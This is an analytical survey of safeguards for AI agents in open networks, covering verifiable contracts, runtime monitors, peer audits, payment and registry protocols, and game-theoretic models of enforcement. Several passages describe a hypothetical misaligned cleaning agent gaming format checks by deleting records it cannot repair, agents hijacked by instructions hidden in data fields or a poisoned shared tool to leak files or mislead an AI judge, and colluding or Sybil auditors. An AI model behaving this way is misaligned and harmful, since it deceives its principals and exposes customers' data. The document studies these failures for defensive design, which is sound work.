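# Contracts, Runtime Constraints and Peer Auditing as Safeguards for AI Agents in Open Networks

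## Open agent networks and the three kinds of safeguard

An AI agent is a system that takes actions through software tools, such as sending messages, running code or making payments, with little step-by-step direction from a person. Most current agents have a large language model at their core. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a framework for the Australian government, describes the loop that distinguishes an agent from a model that only answers a prompt. The model plans a step, the surrounding software carries it out, the result returns to the model as new input, and the cycle repeats. An agent's principal is the person or organisation it acts for.

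AI agents increasingly deal with agents that strangers built and run. Researchers and engineers have proposed three kinds of safeguard: contracts whose performance someone can check, rules that software enforces on an agent while it runs, and inspection by other agents.

Three protocols carry much of the traffic on open agent networks. The Model Context Protocol (MCP), which Anthropic introduced in 2024, connects AI applications with external systems (Granados, 2026, *MCP 2026 changes the rules*). Agent2Agent (A2A), which Google published in 2025, standardises how one agent delegates work to another (Ghumare, 2026, *A2A v1.0*). x402, which Coinbase contributed to the Linux Foundation (2026), lets programs pay one another inside ordinary web requests. Newer designs, including the ERC-8004 agent registry and signed payment mandates, add ways to identify agents and to prove that a principal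 approved a purchase.

### What makes a network open

Early agents ran inside a single application, whose owner controlled the model, prompt, tools and permissions. The trusted components were therefore known in advance, as the *OpenAgenet / OAN White Paper* (2026) points out. An open network is one that agents with different owners can join without any single operator vetting or controlling them all. According to *Blockchain Empowered Trustworthy Agent Networks* (2026), agents in these networks typically come and go, advertise abilities that nobody can verify, and pass tasks along chains of other agents.

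In a middle case, several organisations join a marketplace and accept its rules. Reid and colleagues treat this case separately because a mediator can still exclude a member or vouch for one. Nobody has that authority in an open network, and Reid and colleagues advise an organisation to assume that any counterparty may be hostile, however cooperative it seems at first.

Open agent networks are still new. Reid and colleagues consulted companies in mid-2026 and found that few deliberately connected agents to one another, and that most public-facing agents had narrow tasks and strict limits. Consumers have moved faster than companies. OpenClaw, an open-source agent released in January 2026, can check in to flights and work through customer-service systems on the open web, without a register of the parties it may deal with.

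Four assumptions that hold inside one company fail in an open network. The most basic is common ownership. A company can read all its own logs and switch off any of its own agents. *AEP* (2026), a proposal for private agents that collaborate across owners, says that agents with different owners "do not share a single trust boundary". These agents may also follow different policies. Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues (2025) point out in *Virtual Agent Economies* that there may be no party that can see the state of the whole system, and that the agents transact too fast for people to supervise.

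Identity is the next problem, because an agent that cheats can return under another name, and one party can run many Sybil identities, which pretend to be independent of each other. Reid and colleagues report that on Moltbook, a social network for agents, security researchers could establish only about 17,000 human principals behind more than 1.5 million agents, or roughly 88 agents per person. Owning many agents is not in itself fraud, but it makes the number of agents a poor measure of the number of independent parties. Any safeguard that relies on votes, reviews or endorsements has to account for the possibility that many of them come from the same party.

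The other agent's internals are also hidden. Ghumare describes this as a design assumption of A2A, in which the client gets a description of the agent, a task number and the states the task passes through, but not the agent's tools, memory, model or plan. Testing from outside can prove with one example that an agent can do something, but proving that it cannot would take exhaustive tests of a system whose owner may want it to hide the ability.

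Finally, open networks have no shared court. A plaintiff in an ordinary court needs a defendant with a name and an address, and legal recourse is slow compared with agents that act in seconds. Parties who want an enforceable penalty therefore have to arrange it in advance.

### Four sources of harm

Suppose a retailer's agent needs to have a customer file cleaned by merging duplicates and correcting addresses. It finds an agent it has never dealt with and agrees to pay it 100 for the job, on condition that no data leave the agreed machine. The arrangement can go wrong for four different reasons.

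The cleaning agent may simply make an error. It might merge two customers who share a name, or write a backup copy to the wrong place. Errors can be expensive even when no stranger is involved. In *Agent Contracts*, Ye and Tan describe how two agents in an engineering team's own research system got stuck in a loop of asking each other for clarification, which ran for eleven days and cost $47,000.

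The agent may instead have misaligned goals, meaning it competently pursues something its principal did not intend. If its training rewarded files that pass format checks, it might delete every customer record it cannot repair. The file would then pass the checks but be missing some customers.

If the owner is malicious, however, the agent is doing what the owner wants when it copies and sells the file.

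The last source is hijacking. Someone has typed an instruction to send the whole file to an outside address into the comment field of one customer record in the buyer's file. The cleaning agent reads the field and obeys, because a language model receives its instructions and its data as the same kind of text. Neither owner meant any harm. Reid and colleagues describe a hypothetical case of how far such an attack could spread. An attacker alters a popular shared tool so that its answers contain hidden instructions. Some agents obey them, and others summarise the answers for a partner's agent. The summaries carry the instructions to organisations that have no dealings with one another.

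Older work on open systems usually distinguished only two kinds of violation. Artikis and Pitt (2008), for instance, wrote that members may choose not to conform to the norms or may simply fail to. Misaligned and hijacked agents fit neither category well, since their conduct can look deliberate although no owner chose it. The right remedy depends on the cause. A fine may deter an owner who was considering selling the file, but it does not stop a bug that the owner does not know about, and after a hijacking it penalizes an owner who is also a victim. Yet all of these cases may look the same to the buyer, who sees that customer records have turned up where they should not be.

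### Where each safeguard acts

A contract is an explicit agreement that states what an agent must or must not do and what happens if it fails to comply. It is verifiable if someone else can check whether the agent complied. In the cleaning job, the contract serves mainly to fix the price, the deadline, the machine and the tests for a clean file before the job starts. It may also require a stake, money the cleaning agent deposits and loses if it is found to have broken a rule. A judge, which can be a person, a program or a model, decides whether the agent fulfilled the contract.

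The judge needs only the original and finished files to check the cleaning, at least for duplicates and missing customers. The confidentiality clause is much harder to check because a copied file looks exactly like one that nobody copied, so the evidence has to come from the machine. One candidate is an attestation, a statement signed by a party or a piece of hardware, for example that the machine ran a particular program.

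Whether a contract protects confidentiality also depends on where the clause appears in it. Ye and Tan define a contract as seven parts, C = (I, O, S, R, T, Φ, Ψ): inputs, outputs, permitted skills, resource limits, time limits, success criteria and termination conditions. Each success criterion φᵢ has a weight wᵢ, and the agent fulfils the contract when the weights of the criteria it meets total at least a threshold θ. If clean data has a weight of 0.7, confidentiality has a weight of 0.3 and θ is 0.7, an agent that cleans the file perfectly but leaks all of it has still fulfilled the contract. Confidentiality therefore belongs among the permitted skills or the termination conditions, where good work elsewhere cannot make up for a breach, and something has to enforce it while the agent is working.

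A runtime constraint is a rule that software outside the model enforces on each action the agent attempts. This software, called the monitor, checks the attempted action and allows, changes or blocks it. For the cleaning job, a monitor on the agreed machine could let the agent read and write the file but refuse all outgoing connections. To do so, the monitor must intercept every action before it takes effect, on every channel through which data could leave.

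However, many agents rely on a model that runs on its provider's servers, so when such an agent reads the file, it sends customer data off the machine. The parties must either allow that exception or insist on a local model. A strict rule also causes false blocks, in which a monitor or auditor stops or condemns a legitimate action. In this example, the monitor will block the agent from downloading a public list of postcodes, even though the request contains nothing from the file. And if the machine belongs to the cleaning agent's owner, the buyer cannot tell whether the monitor is running at all, so the buyer again needs an attestation.

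In a peer audit, other agents in the network inspect an agent's actions or records. The audit could take place during the job but more naturally follows it. An auditing agent would read the trace, the ordered record of the cleaning agent's actions and their results, and compare a sample of the finished file with the original. The trace has to be complete, and the auditor needs some assurance that nobody has altered it. A tamper-evident log, which makes later changes detectable, provides that assurance but cannot show that every action was recorded.

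Auditing also exposes customer data to another stranger, because the auditor must see the data to check the file. The auditor may be a Sybil identity run by the cleaning agent's owner, or may take part in collusion, which is secret or unsanctioned cooperation between agents against the interests of those they serve or of the network. Even an honest audit comes too late to recover a leaked file, though it can justify taking the stake and warn the next buyer.

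### Roots in earlier research

Most of these ideas are older than language models. In *The Contract Net Protocol* (Smith, 1980), a computer with a task announced it to the network, idle computers submitted bids, and the computer that awarded the contract then monitored the work. The machines were cooperating on a shared problem, so a poor match reduced efficiency, but cheating was not a concern. *An ontology for commitments in multiagent systems* (Singh, 1999) placed such agreements within a social group. A commitment C(x, y, G, p) binds a debtor x to a creditor y to bring about a condition p, and the group G supplies the norms and acts as a court of appeals. In the cleaning job, the two agents are x and y, and p is a clean file with no data lost, but there is no G. In electronic institutions, software takes that role. *Communicating Open Systems*, by d'Inverno, Luck and colleagues, uses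 the Spanish fish market as its model. Agents register, adopt roles such as buyer or seller, and move through "scenes" such as the auction and payment, each with a protocol that fixes which messages they may exchange. *Law-Governed Interaction*, by Minsky and Ungureanu, enforces rules without a central coordinator. Each agent is assigned a controller, a trusted program that stands between the agent and the network and applies the group's law to every message. Under one example law, a client may query a database only while it has budget left, and its controller can enforce this using only that client's record. This is very close to a modern runtime constraint. However, the paper deals with inadvertent violations, such as those caused by bugs or ignorance of the law, and leaves malicious ones to separate work.

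### Kinds of evidence

There are five kinds of evidence on these safeguards, each useful for a different question about the cleaning job. Protocol specifications show whether the two agents could express the confidentiality clause and which checks a conforming system must make. If its assumptions hold, theory can establish how large a stake would make selling the file unprofitable, or what no monitor could detect. Controlled experiments measure how often a given safeguard stops a given attack under conditions the researchers chose. Measurements of live networks show whether agents actually post stakes or submit to audits, but they capture only conduct that leaves a record. Investigations of incidents, including those of 2026, can show how a real failure got past the safeguards in place, but not how often such failures occur.

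## What current protocols and designs specify

No single standard covers the whole cleaning job. The two agents need one protocol to find each other, another to pay, and others to show who approved the payment and specify what happens if the file comes back wrong. *Agent-to-Agent Finance* (Gong, 2026) treats identity, authorisation, payment and verification as distinct parts of the infrastructure, and different groups are writing standards for each. *The Alphabet Soup of Agentic Standards* (PYMNTS, 2026) warns merchants against waiting for one protocol to win, because probably none will.

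### Six bases of trust

Under each of these designs, the retailer has to believe something about the cleaning agent or about someone who vouches for it. *Inter-Agent Trust Models* (Hu and Rong, 2025) compares the main protocols with older research on trust between programs and sorts the possible grounds for trust into six types.

| Basis | What the cleaning agent offers | What the retailer has to believe |
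|---|---|---|
| Claim | Its own description of its skills and rules | The description is honest and correct |
| Brief | A signed credential, usually from someone else, such as an auditor | The issuer is competent and honest, and would have withdrawn the credential if the agent had changed |
| Proof | Cryptographic evidence, such as a tamper-evident log or a hardware attestation | The cryptography and hardware are sound, and the evidence covers what matters |
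| Stake | A deposit | The owner minds losing it, and someone will detect and prove a breach |
| Reputation | Ratings from earlier customers | The customers were real and independent, and the agent will behave as it did before |
| Constraint | Limits on what it is able to do | The limits cover every dangerous action, and the agent cannot get round them |

A2A relies mostly on agents' claims about themselves. Each agent publishes an Agent Card that describes its skills, and the survey *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026) points out that nobody vouches for the card's accuracy. A credential signed by an auditor is better evidence, since an agent cannot get the signature just by claiming a skill. But the auditor may have tested a version of the agent that its owner has since replaced.

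Stakes and reputations work by giving the owner something to lose, so they do little about a first offence or one that nobody notices. An agent can also build a good reputation easily by accepting only simple, low-risk jobs, as *Intelligent AI Delegation* (2026) notes, or it can behave well for months and then cheat on a valuable contract. Good reviews do not protect the cleaning agent from an instruction hidden in a comment field. Constraints help in that case because they limit the damage the agent can do, whatever it has decided.

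Hu and Rong conclude that no basis is enough alone and that checks should get stricter as the possible harm grows. They consider self-descriptions and credentials enough for reading public data, but for actions with serious consequences they want attestations, proofs or several independent validators, along with narrow permissions and a deposit or insurance that matches the worst-case loss. Reputation may help rank the candidates but cannot replace a proof. A job that hands over customer data would need checks near the strictest level.

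They argue from known attacks and the design documents, which gives good reasons for combining safeguards but doesn't measure how much harm a combination prevents. They also assume a platform that can intercept a risky action and require stronger evidence before allowing it. In an open network, the retailer would have to build those checks into its own systems.

### Finding the agent: ERC-8004

The retailer's agent first has to find someone to do the work. *ERC-8004* (De Rossi, Crapis and Ellis, 2025) proposed three public registries on Ethereum and compatible blockchains, shared ledgers that no single party can rewrite.

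The identity registry gives the cleaning agent a number and a transferable token. The token points to a file with the agent's name, a description, the addresses where other agents can reach it and, optionally, the kinds of trust it supports. The registry can show that the file belongs to that number but, according to the later text of Ethereum's *ERC-8004*, cannot guarantee that the advertised skills work or that the agent is harmless.

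Whoever holds the token owns the agent. Ratings attach to the agent's number, so a fraudster could buy an established agent and inherit its reputation. An owner can also change the agent without selling it. A developer in the public discussion of *ERC-8004* objected that an agent's signed identity does not include its language model, although a different model may behave very differently.

After the job, the retailer's agent can post a rating in the reputation registry. *Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?* (Xiong, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes the deployed registry. Each rating has a number and two free-form tags for what it measures, such as uptime, and may link to a file with proof of payment. Customers can revoke a rating but not erase it, and anyone can reply to it. The registry rejects ratings from an agent's own controllers, but a controller can still rate the agent from a second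 account.

The specification acknowledges that Sybil identities can still inflate scores, and it relies on other services to decide which reviewers to trust. According to *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto*, many such fixes in practice reintroduce the trusted authorities that the design was supposed to make unnecessary. The survey also notes that a leak of private data may be hard to trace to one agent. A retailer might therefore give five stars to an agent that sold its private data.

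The validation registry comes closest to a peer audit. The cleaning agent's owner names a validator and supplies a pointer to everything needed to check the job, and the validator responds with a score from 0 to 100. The validator might run the job again, check a cryptographic proof or give a judgement. Only the agent's owner or operator can file the request, so they choose who checks the agent's work unless the retailer has insisted on a validator beforehand. The registry imposes no penalty for a bad score because the specification leaves deposits and fines to other protocols.

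The identity and reputation registries went live on Ethereum on 29 January 2026 and on two other blockchains, Base and BNB Smart Chain, a few days later. By mid-May they held more than 170,000 agents, though most of the entries were placeholders. Agents could not yet use the validation registry, the part of ERC-8004 that deals with checking work, for real jobs. In April, Quicknode's developer reference *Contract addresses + ABIs* listed it on test networks only, pending work on hardware attestation, and Xiong and colleagues observed no working deployment on the three blockchains they studied.

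### Showing that the retailer agreed to pay: AP2

Once the retailer's agent has chosen a cleaner, the cleaner needs to know that the agent is allowed to spend the money. The Agent Payments Protocol (AP2), which Google introduced in 2025 with PayPal and other companies, uses mandates for this, which are signed records of what the principal authorised.

AP2's current specification, *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)*, has two linked mandates. The Checkout Mandate covers what the agent is buying, and the Payment Mandate covers the payment. Each has a matching receipt, and the parties can use the mandates as evidence in a dispute. According to FARIGATE, which sells software that checks mandates, version 0.1 instead had separate mandates for the customer's intent, the cart and the payment.

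According to the FIDO Alliance, version 0.2 also lets an agent make purchases when no person is present, on instructions its principal approved in advance. The retailer could sign a mandate to spend up to 100 on cleaning one file and leave its agent to find a supplier. If the agent then tried to pay 300, the mandate would show that it had exceeded its authority.

The mandate would not show that the purchase was sensible. Hu and Rong, who examined the earlier version, note that mandates attest to authorisation but leave open whether the agent reasoned correctly. If the retailer's agent read a hidden instruction and spent 90 on a second, useless cleaning, the payment would still be within the limit and the mandate would still be valid. Hu and Rong also found no standard deposit or reputation score in AP2. When something goes wrong, the parties rely on chargebacks, insurance and the payment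 system's liability rules.

Google gave AP2 to the FIDO Alliance, a nonprofit industry group, in April 2026 (Nawrocki, *Google Donates Its Agentic Payments Protocol to the FIDO Alliance*, 2026). There is little evidence that AP2 is widely used. Lumar's *AP2*, a vendor's reference page, described adoption as "early pilots" in July 2026. EMVCo, the card industry's standards body, is developing a competing way to show card companies what a consumer authorised an agent to do (PYMNTS, *EMVCo Framework Targets Consumer Intent in Agentic Payments*, 2026). The approaches may converge somewhat, since PYMNTS's *AI Competitors Team to Prevent Agentic Fragmentation* (2026) describes rival AI companies working together on agent protocols.

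### Making someone liable: PACT

None of the standards above determines who owes what when the work is wrong. *PACT* (Sharma, 2026) proposes a contract format that does. It is an individual Internet-Draft, meaning that Sharma submitted it to the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF) but the IETF has not adopted it. Its second version dates from September 2026. Its worked example is a data transformation much like the cleaning job, so the draft is easy to follow from signature to penalty.

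The two agents first sign a contract that names the buyer, the seller and a facilitator. The facilitator is a service that holds the money and applies the agreed terms, but it may not judge the work. The contract fixes the price, the deadline and the tests that a clean file must pass. It identifies the tests by a hash, a short fingerprint that changes if anyone alters them. The first draft of PACT lacked this protection, so a buyer could have swapped the tests after signing, failed the file against the new ones and made the seller lose its deposit.

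The tests must also cover completeness. If a contract required only that 99% of the returned rows be valid, the seller could return a single valid row out of millions and get paid. A completeness test also helps against a misaligned agent that deletes every customer record it cannot repair. However, it could miss a few improper deletions, because the threshold has to allow for rows legitimately removed when duplicates are merged.

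The format handles confidentiality less well. The parties can include it in an optional list of constraints, but the agreed tests check only the finished file, which cannot reveal a leak.

The buyer then locks the price of 100 with the facilitator. Sharma uses a deposit of 10% of the price, so the cleaning agent would post 10. A small separate fund pays for checking. The facilitator must reject the contract if the deposit is too small for the declared chance of catching a breach.

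When the work is done, the cleaning agent submits a signed delivery record with fingerprints of the finished file and the input it used. If no valid record arrives by the deadline, the facilitator returns the 100 and compensates the buyer from the deposit. If a valid record does arrive, a verifier runs the agreed tests and signs a verdict. The verifier must be independent of both parties, which the facilitator checks by comparing identifiers. This check prevents the cleaning agent from verifying its own work under its own name, but not under a separate identity it secretly controls (a Sybil identity).

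If the file passes, the facilitator pays the seller but keeps the deposit for a while longer, one hour in the example. During that time anyone may submit evidence that the file fails the tests. If the file fails at the first verdict, the buyer gets the 100 back. The facilitator then takes money from the deposit to compensate the buyer for any remaining loss and reward whoever exposed the fault.

A buyer is much worse off when a challenge overturns an earlier pass, because the 100 has already gone to the seller and the buyer can recover at most the deposit of 10. An hour is also far too short to detect a leak, since stolen customer records may not surface for months. Sharma acknowledges that a seller who stands to lose more than the reward can pay the person who found the fraud to keep quiet. The draft makes such bribes more expensive by paying the full reward to everyone who independently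 discovers the fraud, but a seller can still bribe the discoverer if there is only one.

PACT also covers subcontracting. Suppose the cleaning agent pays a second agent 40 to correct the addresses, and the second agent fails. The second agent's deposit goes towards compensating the cleaning agent, but the cleaning agent still owes the retailer the full remedy under the original contract. Otherwise, an owner could give the risky part of a job to another identity it controls, one with almost no money, and offer only that identity's small deposit as compensation.

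The facilitator must check that the buyer in the subcontract is the seller in the main contract. Otherwise, an attacker could link a competitor's job to a subcontract designed to fail, and the competitor would lose its deposit. The facilitator also holds the main deposit until every subcontract has closed. These rules trace the money through the chain of contracts, but tracing the agents is harder. *A2A Trust* (2026), another individual draft, finds that no current standard fully covers where an agent came from when agents start and call other agents in sequence.

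At the end, the facilitator signs a record of the outcome that later customers can consult, and it can do this without the consent of a seller who lost. But the facilitator holds everyone's money and could keep it. Sharma relies on the signed contracts to expose such a theft, and any consequences for the facilitator would then depend on courts or its reputation.

### Who judges the work

PACT works best when software can decide whether the file is clean. Software can easily count duplicate customer numbers, but deciding whether "J. Smith" and "John Smith" at one address are the same customer may take judgement. The draft has a category for disputes that a jury settles, but the three checking procedures it defines so far can all be repeated by software.

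A participant in the forum discussion of *ERC-8004* described four ways to handle payment for a job like this one. In each, a third party or a program would hold the buyer's money in escrow. The money could be released when a group of voters approved the result, when a third party trusted by both sides reran the job, when the seller submitted a hardware proof that the job ran, or automatically if the buyer didn't object in time. All four leave the buyer with some risk, because voters may collude, the party rerunning the job may be incompetent, a job can run correctly and still produce a poor file, and a buyer who hasn't noticed the damage won't object.

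*Distributional AGI Safety* (Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues, 2025), from Google DeepMind, proposes holding payment in a smart contract, a program that moves money when set conditions are met. Such a program cannot assess the quality of open-ended work, so an AI judge reads the result and the contract's terms and returns a pass or a fail, which determines whether the smart contract releases the payment.

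This would extend contracts to work that fixed tests cannot assess, but attackers could also target the judge. They could use the instruction in the customer's comment field to tell the judge to pass the file. Tomašev and colleagues recognise this danger and say that independent bodies should supply the judges, with strict performance assessments and protection against manipulation. The retailer would still have to trust whoever chooses and tests the judge.

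### Layered defences

The judge is one part of a larger scheme in *Distributional AGI Safety*. The paper warns that general intelligence might first appear in a network of narrower agents that pool their skills, where tests of individual agents could miss it. It proposes four layers of defence: market rules, minimum safety standards for each agent, monitoring and oversight, and external regulation.

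The market rules contain most of the contract mechanisms. An agent would have to put a deposit in escrow before accepting any task with serious consequences. If an independent AI overseer found that the agent had acted maliciously or negligently, the deposit would go to the injured party or to an insurance pool. An append-only ledger would record agents' transactions and decisions, with each entry linked by a hash to the previous one so that any later change breaks the chain. Every agent would also have a cryptographic identity tied to its owner's verified legal identity.

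The last requirement would help the retailer a great deal, because it would give the retailer the name and address of someone to sue. However, someone has to run the directory and turn away agents whose owners cannot be verified. The scheme therefore suits a marketplace with an operator better than an open network, and Tomašev and colleagues say they have a future, large-scale network in mind.

They expect the combination to be robust if the layers' failures are largely uncorrelated. Suppose each of four safeguards misses one attack in ten. If they fail independently, only one attack in 10,000 gets past all four. If they all miss the same attacks, one in ten gets through, the same as with a single safeguard. There is reason to expect shared failures here, because the cleaning agent, the judge and the overseer may all run on the same language model, and a single hidden instruction might work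 on each of them. The ledger does not have that weakness, but it only records what happened. Measuring how far the failures overlap would take experiments that try the same attacks on several safeguards at once.

### What signatures, attestations and proofs establish

Much of the evidence in these designs comes from cryptography. It is strong evidence, but about narrow facts.

A digital signature shows that someone who held a particular key signed exactly this text. Sharma points out that linking the key to the named company depends on the identity system behind it. The retailer also learns little from a signature about why the agent signed, because a hijacked agent still has its key and can produce a valid signature on a harmful order.

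Hardware attestations usually come from a trusted execution environment, a protected area of a processor. The hardware takes a fingerprint of the program loaded there and signs the fingerprint, so a remote party can check which program is running. This is probably the most useful evidence available for the confidentiality clause, because the retailer could release the file only to a machine that attests to running the agreed monitor. The retailer must still trust the chip's manufacturer and have someone examine the monitor for flaws. Hu and Rong add that attackers may extract secrets through side channels, such as the timing of a computation, or tamper with the hardware before it reaches the user.

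A cryptographic proof of computation shows that a stated program, run on a particular input, produced a particular output. With a zero-knowledge proof, the retailer can check this without trusting the cleaning agent's hardware or seeing data that the agent wants to keep private, but such proofs take a lot of computation to generate. Running the job again is a simpler check, but it works poorly for language models because they can give different answers to the same input. Sharma notes that an honest agent may therefore fail the comparison, and a dishonest one can blame chance for the difference.

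None of this evidence shows that the work was good or that anyone's intentions were honest. The misaligned agent that deletes difficult customers could sign its delivery, run the agreed program on attested hardware and prove that its model produced the file. These checks would all pass because the fault lies in what the model learned to do. Hu and Rong write that proofs "guarantee integrity, not alignment". They also warn that an agent may prove only the actions that make it look good, so a contract has to specify which actions need proof.

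### From a coherent design to a working one

Sharma's revision of PACT shows how a careful reading of a specification can reveal whether its rules fit together. The first draft required the final record of a contract to include the records of its subcontracts, but allowed a subcontract to finish later than the main contract. A facilitator that followed the rules could therefore be unable to close the job. The draft also put payments in the wrong order and gave a defrauded buyer nothing from the seller's deposit. Reviewers found most of the faults by attacking the text, before anyone had lost money. The new version includes a program that runs 66 checks on its formats, fingerprints and rules.

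But Sharma knows of no buyer, seller or facilitator that has exchanged messages under PACT. The draft defines success as two independently built facilitators settling contracts between agents that use different software. That would show that the system runs, but not that it would stop an agent from leaking the file.

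## Theory of contracts, penalties and reputation

In Sharma's example, the cleaning agent deposits 10 on a job worth 100. Whether 10 is enough to protect the customer file depends on how much the agent could earn by selling it and how likely it is to get caught. Game theory can be used to work this out, with models that assume an agent always chooses the most profitable option. That assumption fairly describes an owner who would sell the file for a profit. It fits errors, misaligned goals and hijacking less well, because in those cases a penalty can only give the owner a reason to test the agent before deploying it.

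### Contracts that change the payoffs

Suppose two retailers' agents clean each other's customer files, which costs each of them 1. Either agent can also sell a copy of the file it receives, earning 1 and costing the other 2. If neither sells, each ends up with −1. If only one sells, it gets 0 and the other gets −3. If both sell, each gets −2. Selling leaves an agent better off by 1 whatever the other does, so it is a dominant strategy. Both therefore sell, and both do worse than if neither had. This is a Prisoner's Dilemma, where keeping the file confidential is "cooperating" and selling it is "defecting".

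*Get It in Writing* (Christoffersen, Haupt and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) uses the same payoffs to introduce formal contracting. A formal contract moves rewards between the agents depending on the state and each agent's actions, but it does not forbid any action. If agent i would normally receive Rᵢ(s, a) in state s after the combined actions a, it instead receives Rᵢ(s, a) + θᵢ(s, a), where the transfers θᵢ to all the agents add up to zero. One agent proposes the contract, which may include a payment on signing, and any agent can veto it.

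In their example, a defector pays the other agent 1.5. If both defect, the two fines cancel out. The table gives an agent's payoff without the contract, with it, and with a fine that the enforcer collects only with probability q.

| Agent's choice | Other cooperates | Other defects |
|---|---|---|
| Cooperate, no contract | −1 | −3 |
| Defect, no contract | 0 | −2 |
| Cooperate, certain fine | −1 | −1.5 |
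| Defect, certain fine | −1.5 | −2 |
| Cooperate, uncertain fine | −1 | −3 + 1.5q |
| Defect, uncertain fine | −1.5q | −2 |

If the fine is certain to be imposed, cooperating is better by 0.5 whatever the other agent does. Both agents also want to sign, because each can expect a payoff of −1 with the contract and −2 without it.

The agents have to commit to the payment before they act. An agent that promises a gift in return for cooperation has no reason to hand it over afterwards, and Christoffersen and colleagues cite an earlier proof that voluntary gifts cannot change a game's equilibria. Escrow solves this problem in practice because the retailer locks up the payment before the cleaning starts.

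The main theorem in *Get It in Writing* extends the result from this small example to Markov games, where the agents' actions affect which state comes next. It concerns subgame-perfect equilibria, in which no agent could gain by changing only its own strategy at any point in the game, even at points that play never reaches. This rules out empty threats. The theorem shows that if one agent can propose any contract from a sufficiently rich set, every subgame-perfect equilibrium is jointly optimal, meaning that it maximises the agents' total reward.

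In the proof, the other agents will not accept less than they would get without a contract, so the proposer can get at most the best possible total minus these fallback payoffs. It can reach this limit with a contract that fines any agent that departs from the best joint plan as much as an agent could earn in the whole game, and charges each of the others a signing fee equal to that agent's gain from the deal. Since the proposer keeps everything above the fallback payoffs, it wants the total to be as large as possible.

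The outcome is efficient but can be very unequal. In the example of the two files, the best total is −2, and the other agent's fallback, if both sell the files, is also −2. The proposer can therefore charge a signing fee of 1 and end up with 0, leaving the other agent with −2. Christoffersen and colleagues suggest limiting the transfers where fairness matters, though this may reduce the total reward.

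Open networks rarely meet the theorem's assumptions. The contract must be able to depend on the full state and on every agent's actions. A simpler contract is enough if the next state always reveals who departed from the plan, but a secret sale does not change the cleaned file. Only one agent can propose contracts, because with several proposers an agent might prefer a wasteful contract now if it improves its bargaining position later. The theorem also assumes automatic enforcement. The transfers are part of the agents' rewards, so there is "no concept of 'breaking' a contract", and the model does not cover an agent that can empty its account and disappear.

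### When the fine is uncertain

The last two rows of the table show the effect of unreliable enforcement. If the other agent cooperates, cooperating is better when −1 > −1.5q, or q > 2/3. If the other agent defects, cooperating is better when −3 + 1.5q > −2, which gives the same threshold. At q = 0.5 the contract is still in force, but an agent facing a cooperator loses less by defecting (0.75) than by cooperating (1).

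A larger fine can make up for weak enforcement. Defecting always gains an agent 1, so a fine deters it when the fine multiplied by q, the probability of being fined, is more than 1. The fine must exceed 2 at q = 0.5 and 10 at q = 0.1. This works only if the agent has the money to pay.

Agents can share their rewards instead of fining each other. Willis, Du and colleagues (2023) calculate the largest share of its own reward that each agent can keep while cooperation remains dominant. In the game above, suppose each agent keeps a share k of its own payoff and takes on a share 1 − k of the other's. An agent that defects against a cooperator then gets −3(1 − k), which is worse than the −1 it would get by cooperating when k is below 2/3. The limit is the same if the other agent defects. Each agent must therefore bear more than a third of the other's losses.

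This means the agents do not have to list every forbidden action, which helps when breaches are hard to define. But someone must still be able to see the rewards, and an owner who secretly sells a customer file is unlikely to report the income. Willis and colleagues leave open how to enforce the commitment.

### Repetition, reputation, mediation and contracts

Contracts are one of several ways to support cooperation. *CoopEval* (Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) gives a single theorem that covers four of them. The theorem applies to games in which everyone chooses once, at the same time, and some combination of choices would be better for everyone than a Nash equilibrium, where no agent gains by changing its choice alone. For such a game, each of the four mechanisms has a subgame-perfect equilibrium that achieves those better payoffs.

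In the repeated game, the agents play again with probability δ after each round. Each cooperates until someone defects, and from then on they all defect. In the example of the two files, selling raises an agent's payoff by 1 in the current round and lowers it by 1 in every later round. The expected number of later rounds is δ/(1 − δ), so cooperation holds if δ is at least 1/2. A δ that high is plausible for two companies that trade every week, but not for a retailer that needs one file cleaned and may never meet the cleaning agent again.

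With reputation, an agent deals with a series of new partners who can see its past, instead of one regular partner. The proof uses a rule in which an agent loses its good standing only by defecting against partners who are all in good standing. To apply this rule, an agent must know the histories of its partner and of that partner's earlier partners, so that it can distinguish cheating from justified punishment of a cheat. A star rating does not contain this information. As with a regular partner, the agents must also be likely enough to keep playing.

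A mediator is a trusted third party that publishes in advance how it will act on behalf of agents that delegate their choice to it. If everyone delegates, it cooperates for all of them, and if anyone refuses, it defects for the rest. The contract in the proof is simpler. Each agent that cooperates collects a large payment from every other agent, so the payments cancel out when all agents cooperate.

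Tewolde and colleagues warn that the theorem does not exclude bad equilibria. In the social dilemmas they study, universal defection remains a subgame-perfect equilibrium under all four mechanisms, with everyone rejecting any proposed contract. This seems to conflict with the theorem in *Get It in Writing*, under which every equilibrium is good. The difference probably comes from how agents accept a contract. Christoffersen and colleagues argue that the proposer could always improve its offer slightly, so that the others would lose something by refusing. But an agent loses by refusing only if its answer can change the outcome, so one that expects another agent to veto the contract loses nothing by vetoing it too.

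According to Tewolde and colleagues, some contract designs exclude the bad outcomes but can divide the gains unequally. Non-binding promises alone do not solve the problem, because defection remains dominant however many are made. In theory, each of the four mechanisms can sustain full cooperation, but their results differed widely when language models used them in experiments.

### Committing by showing the source code

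An agent might also earn trust by letting others read the program that chooses its actions. Moshe Tennenholtz studied this idea in 2004 under the name program equilibrium. Each player submits a program that reads the other players' programs and then chooses an action. In a program equilibrium, no player gains by switching to another program.

A very short program makes cooperation possible in a one-off Prisoner's Dilemma. It cooperates if the other player's program is identical to itself and defects otherwise. If both players submit it, they both cooperate, and a player who submits anything else faces defection. R. Preston McAfee and J. V. Howard showed this in the 1980s, as *A Note on the Compatibility of Different Robust Program Equilibria* (2022) recounts. However, *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents* (2016) points out that adding a comment to one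 copy would make the other copy defect against it, even though the comment doesn't change what the program does.

Later work used proofs about behaviour instead of comparing texts. *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* (Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues, 2026) describes a program called DupocBot, short for "Defect Unless Proof of Cooperation". It searches for a proof, up to a set length, that the other program will cooperate with it. It cooperates if it finds one and defects otherwise. No opponent can exploit it as long as its proof system proves only true statements.

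Two copies of DupocBot cooperate if the allowed proof length is large enough, even though each cooperates only after proving that the other does. This follows from a version of Löb's theorem, a result in mathematical logic. Roughly, if a system can prove that a statement would be true if it were provable, it can prove the statement itself. A proof that both programs cooperate would cause them to cooperate, and by the theorem this is enough for such a proof to exist.

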